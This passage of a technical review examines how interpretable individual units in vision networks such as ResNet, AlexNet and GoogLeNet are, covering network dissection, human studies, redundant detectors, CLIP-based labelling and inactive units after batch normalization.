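Bau and colleagues concluded from these results that ResNet is the most interpretable of the networks they tested. Freiesleben found ResNet's results unimpressive. In his account, only a small fraction of its units pass the cutoff for any concept, only about a quarter of the concepts have a matching unit, and most of those concepts match many units rather than one.

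The first of these statements conflicts with the workshop paper. Object detectors make up 38% of the layer in one version of ResNet-152 and 42% in the other, and detectors for other categories would raise both figures. The error may come from confusing *D* with *U*. Unique detectors are few compared with 2,048 units, but most detectors are not unique.

His figure of a quarter would mean about 300 matched concepts, but it is harder to check because the totals for all categories appear only in charts. If it holds for the Places version, 84 of the 300 are objects, and the other 216 or so share at most 1,274 units, or about six each. Objects, at 9.2 units each, would then have more duplicates than the other categories do on average.

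A quarter is also not clearly a poor result. Many of Broden's concepts may be useless for classifying scenes, and no unit can pass the cutoff for a concept that covers too much of the image.

Freiesleben's claim about duplicates is well supported. In the Places version, 774 units detect objects, and at most 84 of them (4% of the layer) can be the only unit for their object. He also predicted that removing all 37 airplane units would have little effect on the network's recognition of airplanes. Settling that requires removal experiments.

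The disagreement is partly about what "interpretable" should mean. Bau and colleagues counted each distinct concept once, with no penalty for repeats, so by their measure ResNet, with 84 objects, is more interpretable than AlexNet, with 40. *D*/*U* matters more to someone who hopes to read the network as a list with one unit per concept, and AlexNet's two units per object are much closer to that ideal than ResNet's nine.

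### Asking people instead of matching labels

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared networks in a different way, by showing people what activates a unit and testing whether they could predict its response to a new image. They tested 767 units from nine networks, including GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and several newer designs, to find out whether larger networks and larger training sets had made units easier to understand.

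In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant had to pick the one that activates the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Thirty participants were tested on each unit, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

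When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and none of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet. Two recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), did slightly worse. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of at least 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice, so it could have missed smaller ones.

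This is consistent with the dissection ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues' score is an average over randomly chosen units, so a hundred clear dog units would raise it as much as a hundred clear units for a hundred different objects. Dissection would count those dog units as one unique detector. ResNet can therefore cover more concepts than GoogLeNet even if its typical unit is no easier to understand.

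The two studies also chose units differently. Dissection compared last layers, while Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from layers throughout each network. For GoogLeNet they used only the layers at the end of each Inception module, but for ResNet-50 they also used layers inside the blocks. ResNet-50 is also smaller than the ResNet-152 in the dissection results.

The two lines of work seem to conflict on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that networks with more unique object detectors also tended to provide better features for classifying other image collections. Zimmermann and colleagues found no such relationship between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its score with photographs. This may be partly because Zhou and colleagues included networks trained without human labels, which had few object detectors and low accuracy. These networks formed a separate cluster from the ordinary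 classifiers, and a gap between two clusters can produce a correlation by itself.

The 80% figure also depends on the task being easy. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50, and on a version trained on captioned images, using photographs with less extreme activations. Even a small step down, to the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, sharply reduced people's accuracy. Units that people understood well in the easy test were not always clear in the harder ones. Dissection, which uses tight masks, has a similar limit.

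In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) then replaced the participants with an automated score that correlates well with the human results. The score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of the networks, according to the companion website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

That ranking now looks less certain. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could pass the 2023 test by elimination. Someone who sees that a photograph resembles the weakly activating examples can pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. To check, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Without elimination, accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was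 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. The order reverses when Colin and colleagues measure from the new baselines, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 27 points above. The automated score agrees with the original ranking, but that doesn't answer this objection, because the human scores it reproduces have the same uneven baselines. Colin and colleagues did not run the control on GoogLeNet, so its position on a corrected scale is unknown.

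They also criticized dissection for treating a match with Broden's concepts as the same as being understandable to people. In their own test, participants clicked on the place in a new image where they expected a feature to be active, so there was no wrong answer to eliminate. The test covered six vision transformers and used directions rather than single units, so it can't re-rank ResNet and GoogLeNet. On a scale where chance is 50, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 86, while four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. As in the 2023 study, models that performed better on visual tasks did not tend to have features that people found easier to understand.

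## Several units for one concept

ResNet-152 averages 9 to 11 detectors for each object it matches. These units could be near copies of each other. They could also respond to different variants of a concept, such as left-facing and right-facing dogs, grouped under one coarse label. Or they could share a label even though the network uses them for different things. A reader can treat copies as one unit, but would lose information by doing the same with variants.

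A label and an IoU score can't distinguish these cases. Suppose dogs cover 1% of the pixels, split evenly between left-facing and right-facing dogs, and each unit's mask covers 0.5%. If one unit's mask exactly fills the left-facing dogs and another's exactly fills the right-facing dogs, each has an IoU of 0.5 with "dog". Two identical units that both fill the left-facing dogs also score 0.5 each, so dissection would report two equally good dog detectors either way. Comparing the two masks would show the difference, because the identical units' masks overlap completely, while the left and right units' masks don't overlap at all.

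### When two units can act as one

*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes how units in the same layer can gather during training into groups with similar outputs. One measure of this is the cosine similarity of two units' weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}_1,\mathbf{u}_2) = \frac{\mathbf{u}_1\cdot\mathbf{u}_2}{\|\mathbf{u}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{u}_2\|}$$

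Two ReLU units with a similarity of 1 can work as a single unit. Suppose one unit's sum before the ReLU is *z* and the other's is always *cz*, for some positive number *c*. If a unit in the next layer gives them weights *a*₁ and *a*₂, it receives

$$a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = (a_1 + c\,a_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

With *a*₁ = 0.5, *a*₂ = 0.25 and *c* = 2, the pair has the same effect as one unit with a weight of 1. Duplicates like these would be easy to read, because one only has to find them and add up their weights.

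The detectors in ResNet and GoogLeNet don't look like exact copies. Zhou and colleagues noted that detectors for the same object differ in visual appearance even within one network.

### Families of variants in InceptionV1

The clearest evidence that different units detect variants of the same concept comes from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (2020), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, examines how units connect through their weights. One of its examples is that image classifiers tend to detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then join the two. A later unit can do this by adding its inputs. If the left unit outputs 3 for a left-facing dog and 0 for a right-facing one, and the right unit does the opposite, the sum is 3 for both.

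Broden has a label for dogs but none for the direction they face, so dissection could call all of these units "dog".

Curves are a simpler case. *Curve Detectors* describes a family of InceptionV1 units that each respond most strongly to curves at one orientation and together cover all orientations. The researchers found no meaningful second function for these units. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they set the weights of artificial curve units by hand, and these units responded much like the learned ones across a range of orientations and radii. This suggests that the units in the family share one design and differ mainly in angle.

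*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another oriented family. These units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the boundary between an object and its background. Most of the inputs to unit 110 in module 3a either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The other units in the family follow the same pattern at other angles.

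A family of units can have gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) tested the curve units on synthetic curves and found that no unit was dedicated to some orientations between the units' preferred ones. The researchers then recovered curve detectors for these orientations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Counting the units in a family can therefore underestimate the number of variants that the network represents. The result is compatible with the earlier finding if the neighbouring units respond weakly to curves in the gaps.

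The curve and high-low families are in early layers, while the dissection counts come from the last layers. The dog heads are therefore a better guide than the curves to ResNet's many object detectors.

### A redundancy score without a list of labels

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, introduced a way to compare units by meaning without first giving them labels. It has three steps:

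1. Find the images that activate a unit most, typically 30 of them, and crop each to the part that mattered for the unit.
2. Run the crops through a large general-purpose image model, such as CLIP or DINOv2, which turns each crop into a vector. Images with similar content get similar vectors.
3. Average the vectors to get a single vector for the unit, **ϑ**.

The similarity of two units is the cosine similarity of their vectors. For a layer with *m* units, the redundancy score is the average of each unit's highest similarity to any other unit:

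$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq k}\,\cos(\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k,\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_j)$$

For example, three units A, B and C might have similarities of 0.9 between A and B, 0.2 between A and C, and 0.3 between B and C. The highest similarity is 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C, so the score is the mean of these, (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7.

The score doesn't reflect the size of a group because it counts only each unit's closest partner. A layer of four units scores 0.9 whether the units form two pairs with a similarity of 0.9 or are all similar to each other at 0.9. Dissection would find two units per concept in the first case and four in the second. Wide layers also tend to score higher, since a unit with 2,047 possible partners is more likely to have a close one by chance than a unit with 511.

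Dreyer and colleagues compared the similarity measure with human judgment. Participants saw three sets of images, two from one unit and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. After the researchers excluded participants with poor results, the rest were right 85.6% of the time. Choosing by vector similarity was right more than 97% of the time. The measure is therefore a good way to tell whether two units' images show the same kind of thing.

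The method found more than a hundred units related to dogs in the layer before the output of ResNet50v2, a well-trained ResNet-50. Many of these are probably variants, because ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50 that had less training, ResNet50v2 had more specific concepts, such as the fur textures of particular dogs. The ordinary version used one mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a breed with a white, corded coat, while ResNet50v2 had a concept specific to the breed.

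Other labels merge variants too. When Dreyer and colleagues searched ResNet50v2 for "person", the two closest units were 1,216, which responds to hijabs, and 1,454, which responds to people with dark skin. The network also used unit 1,454 to recognise steel drums, which the researchers flagged as a possible fairness problem. Merging the two units into a single "person" feature would hide this link.

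Among ready-made networks, larger and wider ones such as ResNet101 had higher redundancy scores. In the narrow ResNet18, units were more likely to mix several concepts. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a wide layer has room for several units to represent the same concept, which may make the network more robust, while some units in a narrow layer have to represent more than one. Part of the difference could also come from how the score is calculated, which gives wide layers an advantage.

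### Similar meaning, different work

Dreyer and colleagues warn that semantic redundancy need not mean functional redundancy. Their example is a network that has to tell zebras from boarfish, a striped fish. A unit for zebra stripes and a unit for boarfish stripes have similar meanings, but they support different answers, so the network can't replace one with the other.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) has a less tidy example. The researchers found a volleyball concept in a ResNet-50 that a smaller ResNet-18 did not have, and looked at the units most useful to a regression predicting it. Unit 465 responds to the edge between a volleyball net and the background, and sometimes to other grid-like textures. Unit 297 responds to close-ups of nets that include hands or arms. Unit 340 responds most to athletes in indoor gyms, especially their lower bodies.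 A vocabulary with only the word "net" could give units 465 and 297 the same label, although they respond to different features.

Function can also be measured directly, by asking how much information each unit gives about something the network has to decide. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, proposed two such measures for a set of units *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ and a target *Y*:

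$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)} \qquad\qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y \mid \text{all other units})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The average degree of redundancy, *r̄*, is the number of units that can each supply a typical piece of the information alone. The average degree of vulnerability, *v̄*, is the number of units that are each necessary to supply a typical piece.

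For example, suppose that half of the photographs in a set contain a dog, and that half of those dogs face left and half face right. Let *Y* be whether a photograph contains a dog. Before we look at any unit, the uncertainty about *Y* is 1 bit. If a perfect left-facing-dog unit is active, there is certainly a dog. If it is inactive, the chance of a dog is still one in three. On average 0.69 bits of uncertainty remain, so the unit supplies 0.31 bits. A perfect right-facing-dog unit also supplies 0.31 bits alone, and the two together supply the full bit.

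| Two units labelled "dog" | *r̄* | *v̄* |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that both detect every dog | 2 | 0 |
| One for left-facing and one for right-facing dogs | 0.62 | 1.38 |

Either copy is enough, so neither is essential. The left and right units depend on each other much more than the copies do, even though both have the same label. Whether units are redundant also depends on the task. Two stripe units might be redundant for detecting stripes anywhere in a picture, but not for telling a zebra from a boarfish.

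### Duplicates during training

MIT CSAIL, where Bau and Zhou developed network dissection, published reports on an AlexNet at different points in its training. In an early snapshot, 88 of the 256 units in its conv5 layer are detectors, covering 29 concepts. In a late snapshot, 99 of the units are detectors, covering 61 concepts.

| | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors (*D*) | 88 | 99 |
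| Unique detectors (*U*) | 29 | 61 |
| Detectors per matched concept (*D*/*U*) | 3.03 | 1.62 |
| Detectors with a label that no other detector has | 13 | 38 |
| Largest groups | 10 grass, 10 "mountain snowy", 9 sky, 9 "banded" | 6 tree, 5 grass, 5 "grid" |

The number of detectors rose by an eighth while the number of concepts more than doubled. Each unit keeps its number between snapshots, so we can trace the early duplicates. Of the 29 units for grass, snowy mountains and sky, 19 fell below the cutoff, five kept their label and five changed labels, including a snowy-mountain unit that became a bus detector.

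Some units that at first matched almost nothing later became detectors. Unit 45's best early match was "ceiling", with an IoU of 0.01, and it later detected wheels with an IoU of 0.12. The layer became more varied partly because units in the original groups specialised, and partly because many early duplicates lost their labels while other units gained new ones.

The classification task also affects which concepts have several units. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on scenes and continued its training on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. When they started with ImageNet and continued on scenes, two dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as pastures.

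Dreyer and colleagues varied training more systematically, using small networks trained on a subset of ImageNet. The table shows how their redundancy score, in percent, changed in the layer before the output:

| Change | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | VGG-13 | VGG-13 with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 85.3 → 82.4 | 91.6 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 81.3 | 82.0 → 76.7 |
| 26 classes instead of 2 | 95.0 → 83.6 | 93.8 → 88.3 | 82.2 → 81.5 | 83.8 → 78.9 |
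| Dropout | 84.3 → 83.4 | 88.9 → 89.6 | 81.6 → 85.1 | 79.1 → 81.6 |
| Sparsity penalty | 84.4 → 44.8 | 89.1 → 70.7 | 81.6 → 52.9 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Redundancy fell with longer training in all four networks, but by much less than in the AlexNet snapshots. It was also lower when the networks had to recognise 26 classes than when they only had to tell animals from objects, because training on a task with fewer distinctions does less to make units differ.

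Dropout switches off random units during training, 40% of them in this experiment, so a network that relies on a single unit to detect a concept will often lose that unit. This should favour duplicates, and redundancy did rise in both VGG networks, but it barely changed in the ResNets. A penalty on the size of activations had the largest effect, roughly halving the redundancy score in ResNet34. The VGG with batch normalization was an exception, and its score rose slightly under the penalty.

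These results make it unlikely that architecture alone determines how many units detect the same concept. The many detectors per object in ResNet-152 also depend on how the particular networks were trained.

### What extra width adds

Duplicates could build up as a layer gets wider. In the AlexNet width experiment, the number of matched concepts levels off. If it stays about the same while conv5 grows from 768 to 2,048 units, the layer must end up with more duplicates, more unmatched units, or both.

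Zhou and colleagues suggested that the count may level off because AlexNet has a limited capacity to separate concepts, or because only a limited number of separate concepts help in classifying scenes. Broden's vocabulary could also contribute, since a new unit that detects a concept outside it would not add to the count.

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues studied width without using labels. They took wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of 10. They kept a random group of units in the last layer, set the others to zero and measured the network's error without retraining it.

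Once a group was large enough, the gap between its error and the error of a large ensemble of networks shrank in proportion to 1/√*w*, where *w* is the number of units in the group. Quadrupling the group size therefore halves the gap. Averaging independent measurements reduces noise at the same rate. The minimum group size for this pattern was about 100 of 512 units for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100.

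Above the threshold, a linear formula could also reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from those of a single group, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. Doimo and colleagues call such groups clones. In the wide CIFAR-10 network, the layer contains about five groups of 100 units, each with nearly all of the layer's information.

Each clone of this kind is a whole group of units, so the existence of clones doesn't prove that any two individual units are alike. For example, if three units output *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, any two of them determine the third. The layer can lose any one without losing information, yet all three respond differently, and dissection might give them three different labels.

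The clones also appeared only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training images. ResNet-50 did not reach zero training errors on ImageNet. Even a version with 8,192 units in its last layer, four times the usual number, got about 8% of its training images wrong, and half of the units in that layer could not reconstruct the other half. This counts against the idea that the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet contains several full copies of the same information.

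A result on the ordinary ResNet-50 seems to suggest the opposite. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked random units from the layer before the output of networks trained on ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier on them for a different task. With 20% of ResNet-50's 2,048 units, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the accuracy with all of them.

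How many units the new classifier needs depends heavily on the task. The following shares of each layer can go while the classifier keeps 90% of its full accuracy:

| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

About 205 of ResNet-50's units are enough for CIFAR-10, but about 1,640 are necessary for the 102 classes of flowers. The two studies are therefore compatible, since ResNet-50 has far more information than a ten-class task needs but doesn't have several complete sets of the information needed for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Doimo and colleagues also left the rest of the network unchanged, while Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier that could adapt to the units it had.

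Nanda and colleagues found that this redundancy faded as they made ResNet-50's last layer narrower. With only eight units, the new classifiers needed about 90% of the layer to come close to full accuracy. Training methods meant to make units less correlated made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that this kind of redundancy may be inevitable in a wide enough layer.

Dropping units can also reduce accuracy on some classes while hardly changing the average. When Nanda and colleagues dropped units, the loss in accuracy fell mostly on a few classes, so some of the dropped units must have carried information that the remaining ones did not fully replace.

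### Repeats from one layer to the next

A ResNet's shortcuts can also make a concept recur in the same-numbered unit of successive layers. Suppose a dog unit outputs 3.0 in res5a, and the next two blocks add 0.5 and then −0.2. The same-numbered units in res5b and res5c output 3.5 and 3.3, so all three would probably get the label "dog". Adding up the detectors in all three layers would then count one dog feature three times.

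Such repeats can't explain the duplicates within one layer, since each of the three layers has only one of these units. But if res5b already has several dog units, the shortcut can carry all of them into res5c.

The small corrections that He and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 support the idea that blocks refine a shared set of features. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) adds some indirect support from ResNet-152. It tracked which ImageNet images lie close to each other in each layer. The changes were abrupt, and the largest were in a few layers near the output. Animals and objects separated at about layer 97, and groups for individual classes emerged at about layer 140.

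This fits a network in which many blocks make only small adjustments. But the late changes occur near the last stage, which covers layers 143 to 151, so the representation may still be changing quickly there. A unit in res5c could therefore differ more from its counterpart in res5b than we would expect from the shortcut alone. Dissecting both layers and counting how many same-numbered units keep their label would test this directly.

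## Units that match no concept

Dissection leaves 38% of the units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer without a label. An unlabeled unit may never respond to any image, or it may reliably detect something the Broden dataset doesn't label.

### Five reasons for a missing match

A unit can be unmatched because:

- Broden has no label for what it detects;
- its overlap with a concept is slightly too small;
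- it responds to several unrelated things and overlaps only partly with each;
- its information is in weaker activations, which the mask leaves out;
- it is inactive.

A different check can identify each of these:

| Reason | What to look at | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | the unit's highest activation on a large, varied set of images | zero or almost zero |
| Overlap slightly too small | the share of the mask that lies on the best concept | a large share, but an IoU just under 0.04 |
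| No label in Broden | the most active images, then new images of whatever they have in common | the new images activate the unit too |
| Several unrelated things | the most active images, sorted into groups | new images of each group activate the unit |
| Weaker activations | images from lower in the unit's range | a common theme that the most active images lack |

A unit can have more than one of these problems. It can also be inactive on Broden but active elsewhere, for instance if it detects an ImageNet class that doesn't appear in Broden's images, so the check for inactive units needs varied images.

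### Near misses

MIT CSAIL's report on the conv5 layer of a network trained on Places lists 102 of 256 units as detectors. Grass unit 87 and water unit 96 both have an IoU that rounds to 0.04, so a slightly different set of images could have left them without a label. People could interpret 194 of the 256 conv5 units in the scene-trained AlexNet described earlier. If the two networks are alike, people could interpret at least 92 units that dissection leaves unlabeled.

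When a unit's IoU with a concept is just under the 0.04 threshold, the share of its mask that lies on the concept depends on the concept's size. That share may be almost the whole mask for a large concept, but it is less than a tenth for a small one.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released their code with every unit's best score in each category for both versions of ResNet-152, so units that narrowly miss a match are easy to list. Adding up the detectors in the six categories can understate the unmatched share, because the code can count one unit in several categories. For example, it counts a unit as an object detector if its best object score exceeds 0.04, even if the unit scores higher on a texture.

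### Labels from a larger vocabulary

When a fixed list of concepts lacks the words for a unit, a model can write a description instead. MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) trains a model on phrases that people wrote for the images that most activate each unit, then uses it to write phrases for new units.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided the need for human descriptions by using CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Their method needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, for which they usually took the 20,000 most common in English. It has three steps:

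1. Use CLIP to score how well every word fits every image.
2. Run the images through the network under study and record each unit's average activation on each image.
3. Give each unit the word that best fits its most active images, with a deduction for words that also fit other units' images.

For a word *t* and a unit *k* whose most active images are *B_k*, the score is

$$\mathrm{sim}(t,k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

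Here *p*(*t* | *B_k*) is the probability that the word describes the unit's images, *p*(*t*) is its average over all units in the layer, and λ sets the size of the deduction. Suppose λ is 1. "Animal" has a probability of 0.2 for this unit and 0.1 on average, and "spaniel" has 0.1 for this unit and 0.01 on average. "Animal" then scores log 2 ≈ 0.7 and "spaniel" scores log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the unit gets the more specific label, "spaniel".

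Oikarinen and Weng tested the effect of the vocabulary on the output units of ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the ImageNet class names. They measured how close in meaning each returned word was to the class name, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Word list | Average similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
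| The ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

Including the right words in the list helps much more than making it longer. The 3,000 common words did no better than Broden's smaller set.

A unit may match no concept because the word list lacks the right word or because the image set lacks the right pictures. In dissection, any concept without pictures has an IoU of zero, so no unit can match it. But when Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds, their method still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units.

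### How many units remain unlabelled?

CLIP-Dissect assigns every unit its best-matching word, so counting unmatched units requires a cutoff on the match score. Oikarinen and Weng based theirs on two people's ratings of the labels of 500 random units from five layers of two networks. A label earned 1 point if it fitted most of the unit's ten most active images, 0.5 if it fitted about half of them or was too general, and 0 otherwise. The labels averaged 0.655, and Oikarinen and Weng chose the lowest cutoff at which the remaining labels averaged at least 0.75.

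With this cutoff, 77.8% of the units in an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 69.7% of those in a Places ResNet-18 have a label. That leaves 22% and 30% unmatched, compared with 38% for VGG-16 under dissection. The drop may be real, but the networks, layers and cutoffs all differ, so it's unclear from these figures how much of it comes from the larger vocabulary.

The remaining 22% to 30% is also uncertain. Labels below the cutoff still averaged 0.53, so many of those units have a reasonable description. But the averages imply that only about 58% of the rated units passed the cutoff, probably because the ratings gave each layer equal weight, while more than half of ResNet-50's units in those five layers are in the last one. Labels were worse in the middle layers, averaging 0.41 in the third stage of ResNet-18.

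More recent methods produce more detailed labels. In Describe-and-Dissect, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), one model describes each of the images that most activate a unit, and a language model combines the descriptions. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) reports better labels than dissection, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50. It measures how similar the labels are to class names and how often the labelled concept activates the unit, but it doesn't count the units for which no good label exists.

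### A label for every unit

A method that always returns a label reduces the share of unmatched units to zero without explaining any more units. CLIP-Dissect, for example, gives each unit the label with the highest of 20,000 scores, even when all the scores are poor. It labelled unit 2 in the first layer of ResNet-152 "music", but neither MILAN nor human annotators could find a clear concept for that unit.

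Human raters don't always catch such labels. In a larger study by Oikarinen and Weng, paid raters scored labels from 1 to 5. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57. Words picked at random averaged 2.61, not far below the neutral score of 3, so a rating of 3 is weak evidence that a label is right.

Labels can also name something that merely tends to appear with the right concept. CLIP-Dissect averages a unit's activation over the image, so it doesn't use information about where the unit is active. It labelled one early ResNet-152 unit "zebra" when the unit probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. It also missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds. Dissection has an advantage with units like these because it compares locations.

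Another test by Oikarinen and Weng shows that a unit's label may reveal little about a network's decision. For each image, they took the ResNet-50 unit that contributed most to the predicted class and guessed the class from that unit's label alone. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. No method should come close to 100%, because a unit can support a class without sharing its meaning, but CLIP-Dissect's free-text labels were more informative than Broden's.

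Several recent papers add checks that could catch an empty label:

- *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, adds a cutoff that adapts to the similarity scores, because not every unit can be expected to have a clear label.
- *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) labels ResNet-50 units 100 times on resampled images to see which labels persist. CLIP-Dissect tended to give more abstract labels than dissection, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".
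- *LINE* (2026) uses the same kind of score as INVERT, for which 0.5 is chance level. Most of its ResNet-50 examples score above 0.95, but INVERT's label "pot" scores only 0.52.

Testing a label on images that weren't used to choose it is more convincing than checking that the label is stable across resamples. Stability alone is not enough, since a method could return "music" on every resample.

### What the mask leaves out

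Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. To examine lower activations too, Oikarinen and Weng took random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the range for some of the easiest units to interpret in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The labels fitted images from the top 0.1% well. Lower in the range, many images showed things only slightly related to the label, although colour units were more consistent.

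Some mixing among a unit's top images is unavoidable. Each class makes up 0.1% of ImageNet's validation set (50 of 50,000 images), so even a perfect detector for one class has images of other things in its top 1%.

Weaker activations can also represent a unit's main concept, as they probably do in the "ocean" unit of ResNet18. If such a unit activated most strongly on a few bright reflections, its mask would outline the reflections, and the unit would probably go unmatched. Repeating dissection with a mask of mid-range activations would reveal the water.

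A unit can also carry information where it is inactive. If it is active everywhere except on sky, its zeros locate the sky, while its highest activations may have nothing in common. The later ResNet design applies no ReLU after the addition, so negative values also pass to the next block. A mask of the highest activations leaves out both the zeros and the negative values.

### How a unit becomes inactive

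Batch normalization and ReLU can together switch a unit off for good. If x̂ is the unit's normalized value, its output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma \hat{x} + \beta)$$

If γ is positive, the output is above zero only where x̂ exceeds −β/γ. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?*, assume that x̂ roughly follows a normal distribution. The unit is then active at a share Φ(β/γ) of positions, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

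| γ | β | x̂ has to exceed | Share of positions where the unit is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.05 | −0.2 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | −4 | 99.997% |

A small γ with a negative β keeps the unit at zero almost everywhere. With a positive β, the same small γ gives a nearly constant output of about 0.2, so the unit is active but carries little information.

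Once a unit has switched off, training rarely makes it active again. Where the unit's output is zero, the ReLU blocks the error signal that would adjust γ and β. If the output is zero on every training image, only weight decay still changes γ and β. It shrinks both toward zero by the same factor, which leaves β/γ unchanged, so the unit stays off. Without normalization, changes in earlier layers might push the unit's values back above zero, but batch normalization resets their mean to 0 before applying γ and β.

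Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for several rounds, raising the learning rate back to 0.1 at the start of each. Collapsed filters appeared only from the second round on, mostly within a few hundred steps of the increase. Removing the ReLU almost eliminated them, but replacing it with a leaky ReLU, which lets through 1% of each negative value, made little difference. In the researchers' mathematical model, the chance of collapse is proportional to the square of the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square of γ.

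In res5c, the ResNet layer that dissection examines, γ and β control only the correction. The block's shortcut adds the input to this correction before the final ReLU. If γ is 0, β is −0.1 and the input from res5b is 3, the output is 2.9, so the unit is active even though its correction is constant. A unit in res5c is inactive only if the correction cancels the input everywhere.

### Counting inactive units

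Researchers use several definitions of an inactive unit, and the counts depend on which they choose.

Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, used the strictest definition, counting a channel as inactive only if it output zero on every ImageNet validation image. After the first layer of ResNet-34, 13 of the 64 channels were inactive, compared with two in the same network without shortcuts.

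Kobayashi and Shouno then added random noise to the inactive channels. Adding it in all 13 raised ResNet-34's loss (its error measure) by 1.27, while the plain network's loss hardly changed. Later layers of ResNet-34 must therefore be sensitive to those channels. Kobayashi and Shouno suspect that the shortcuts are responsible, because they carry each channel forward and later blocks may use an inactive one for their own features. They did not test this, but it would mean that a channel can be inactive in one layer while the channel with the same number is useful in the next.

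Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, counted units across whole ResNets in two ways. They looked for units that are zero more than 99% of the time, and for units with γ between −0.01 and 0.01. Setting those small values of γ to exactly zero did not affect accuracy. The table gives the results for ordinary training, in which all the weights could change:

| Network | Definition of inactive | Initial learning rate | Weight decay | Inactive units |
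|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 on ImageNet, first layer | zero on every validation image | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 13 of 64 |
| The same without shortcuts | zero on every validation image | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2 of 64 |
| ResNets on ImageNet | zero more than 99% of the time | 0.4 | 0.0001 | at most 2% |
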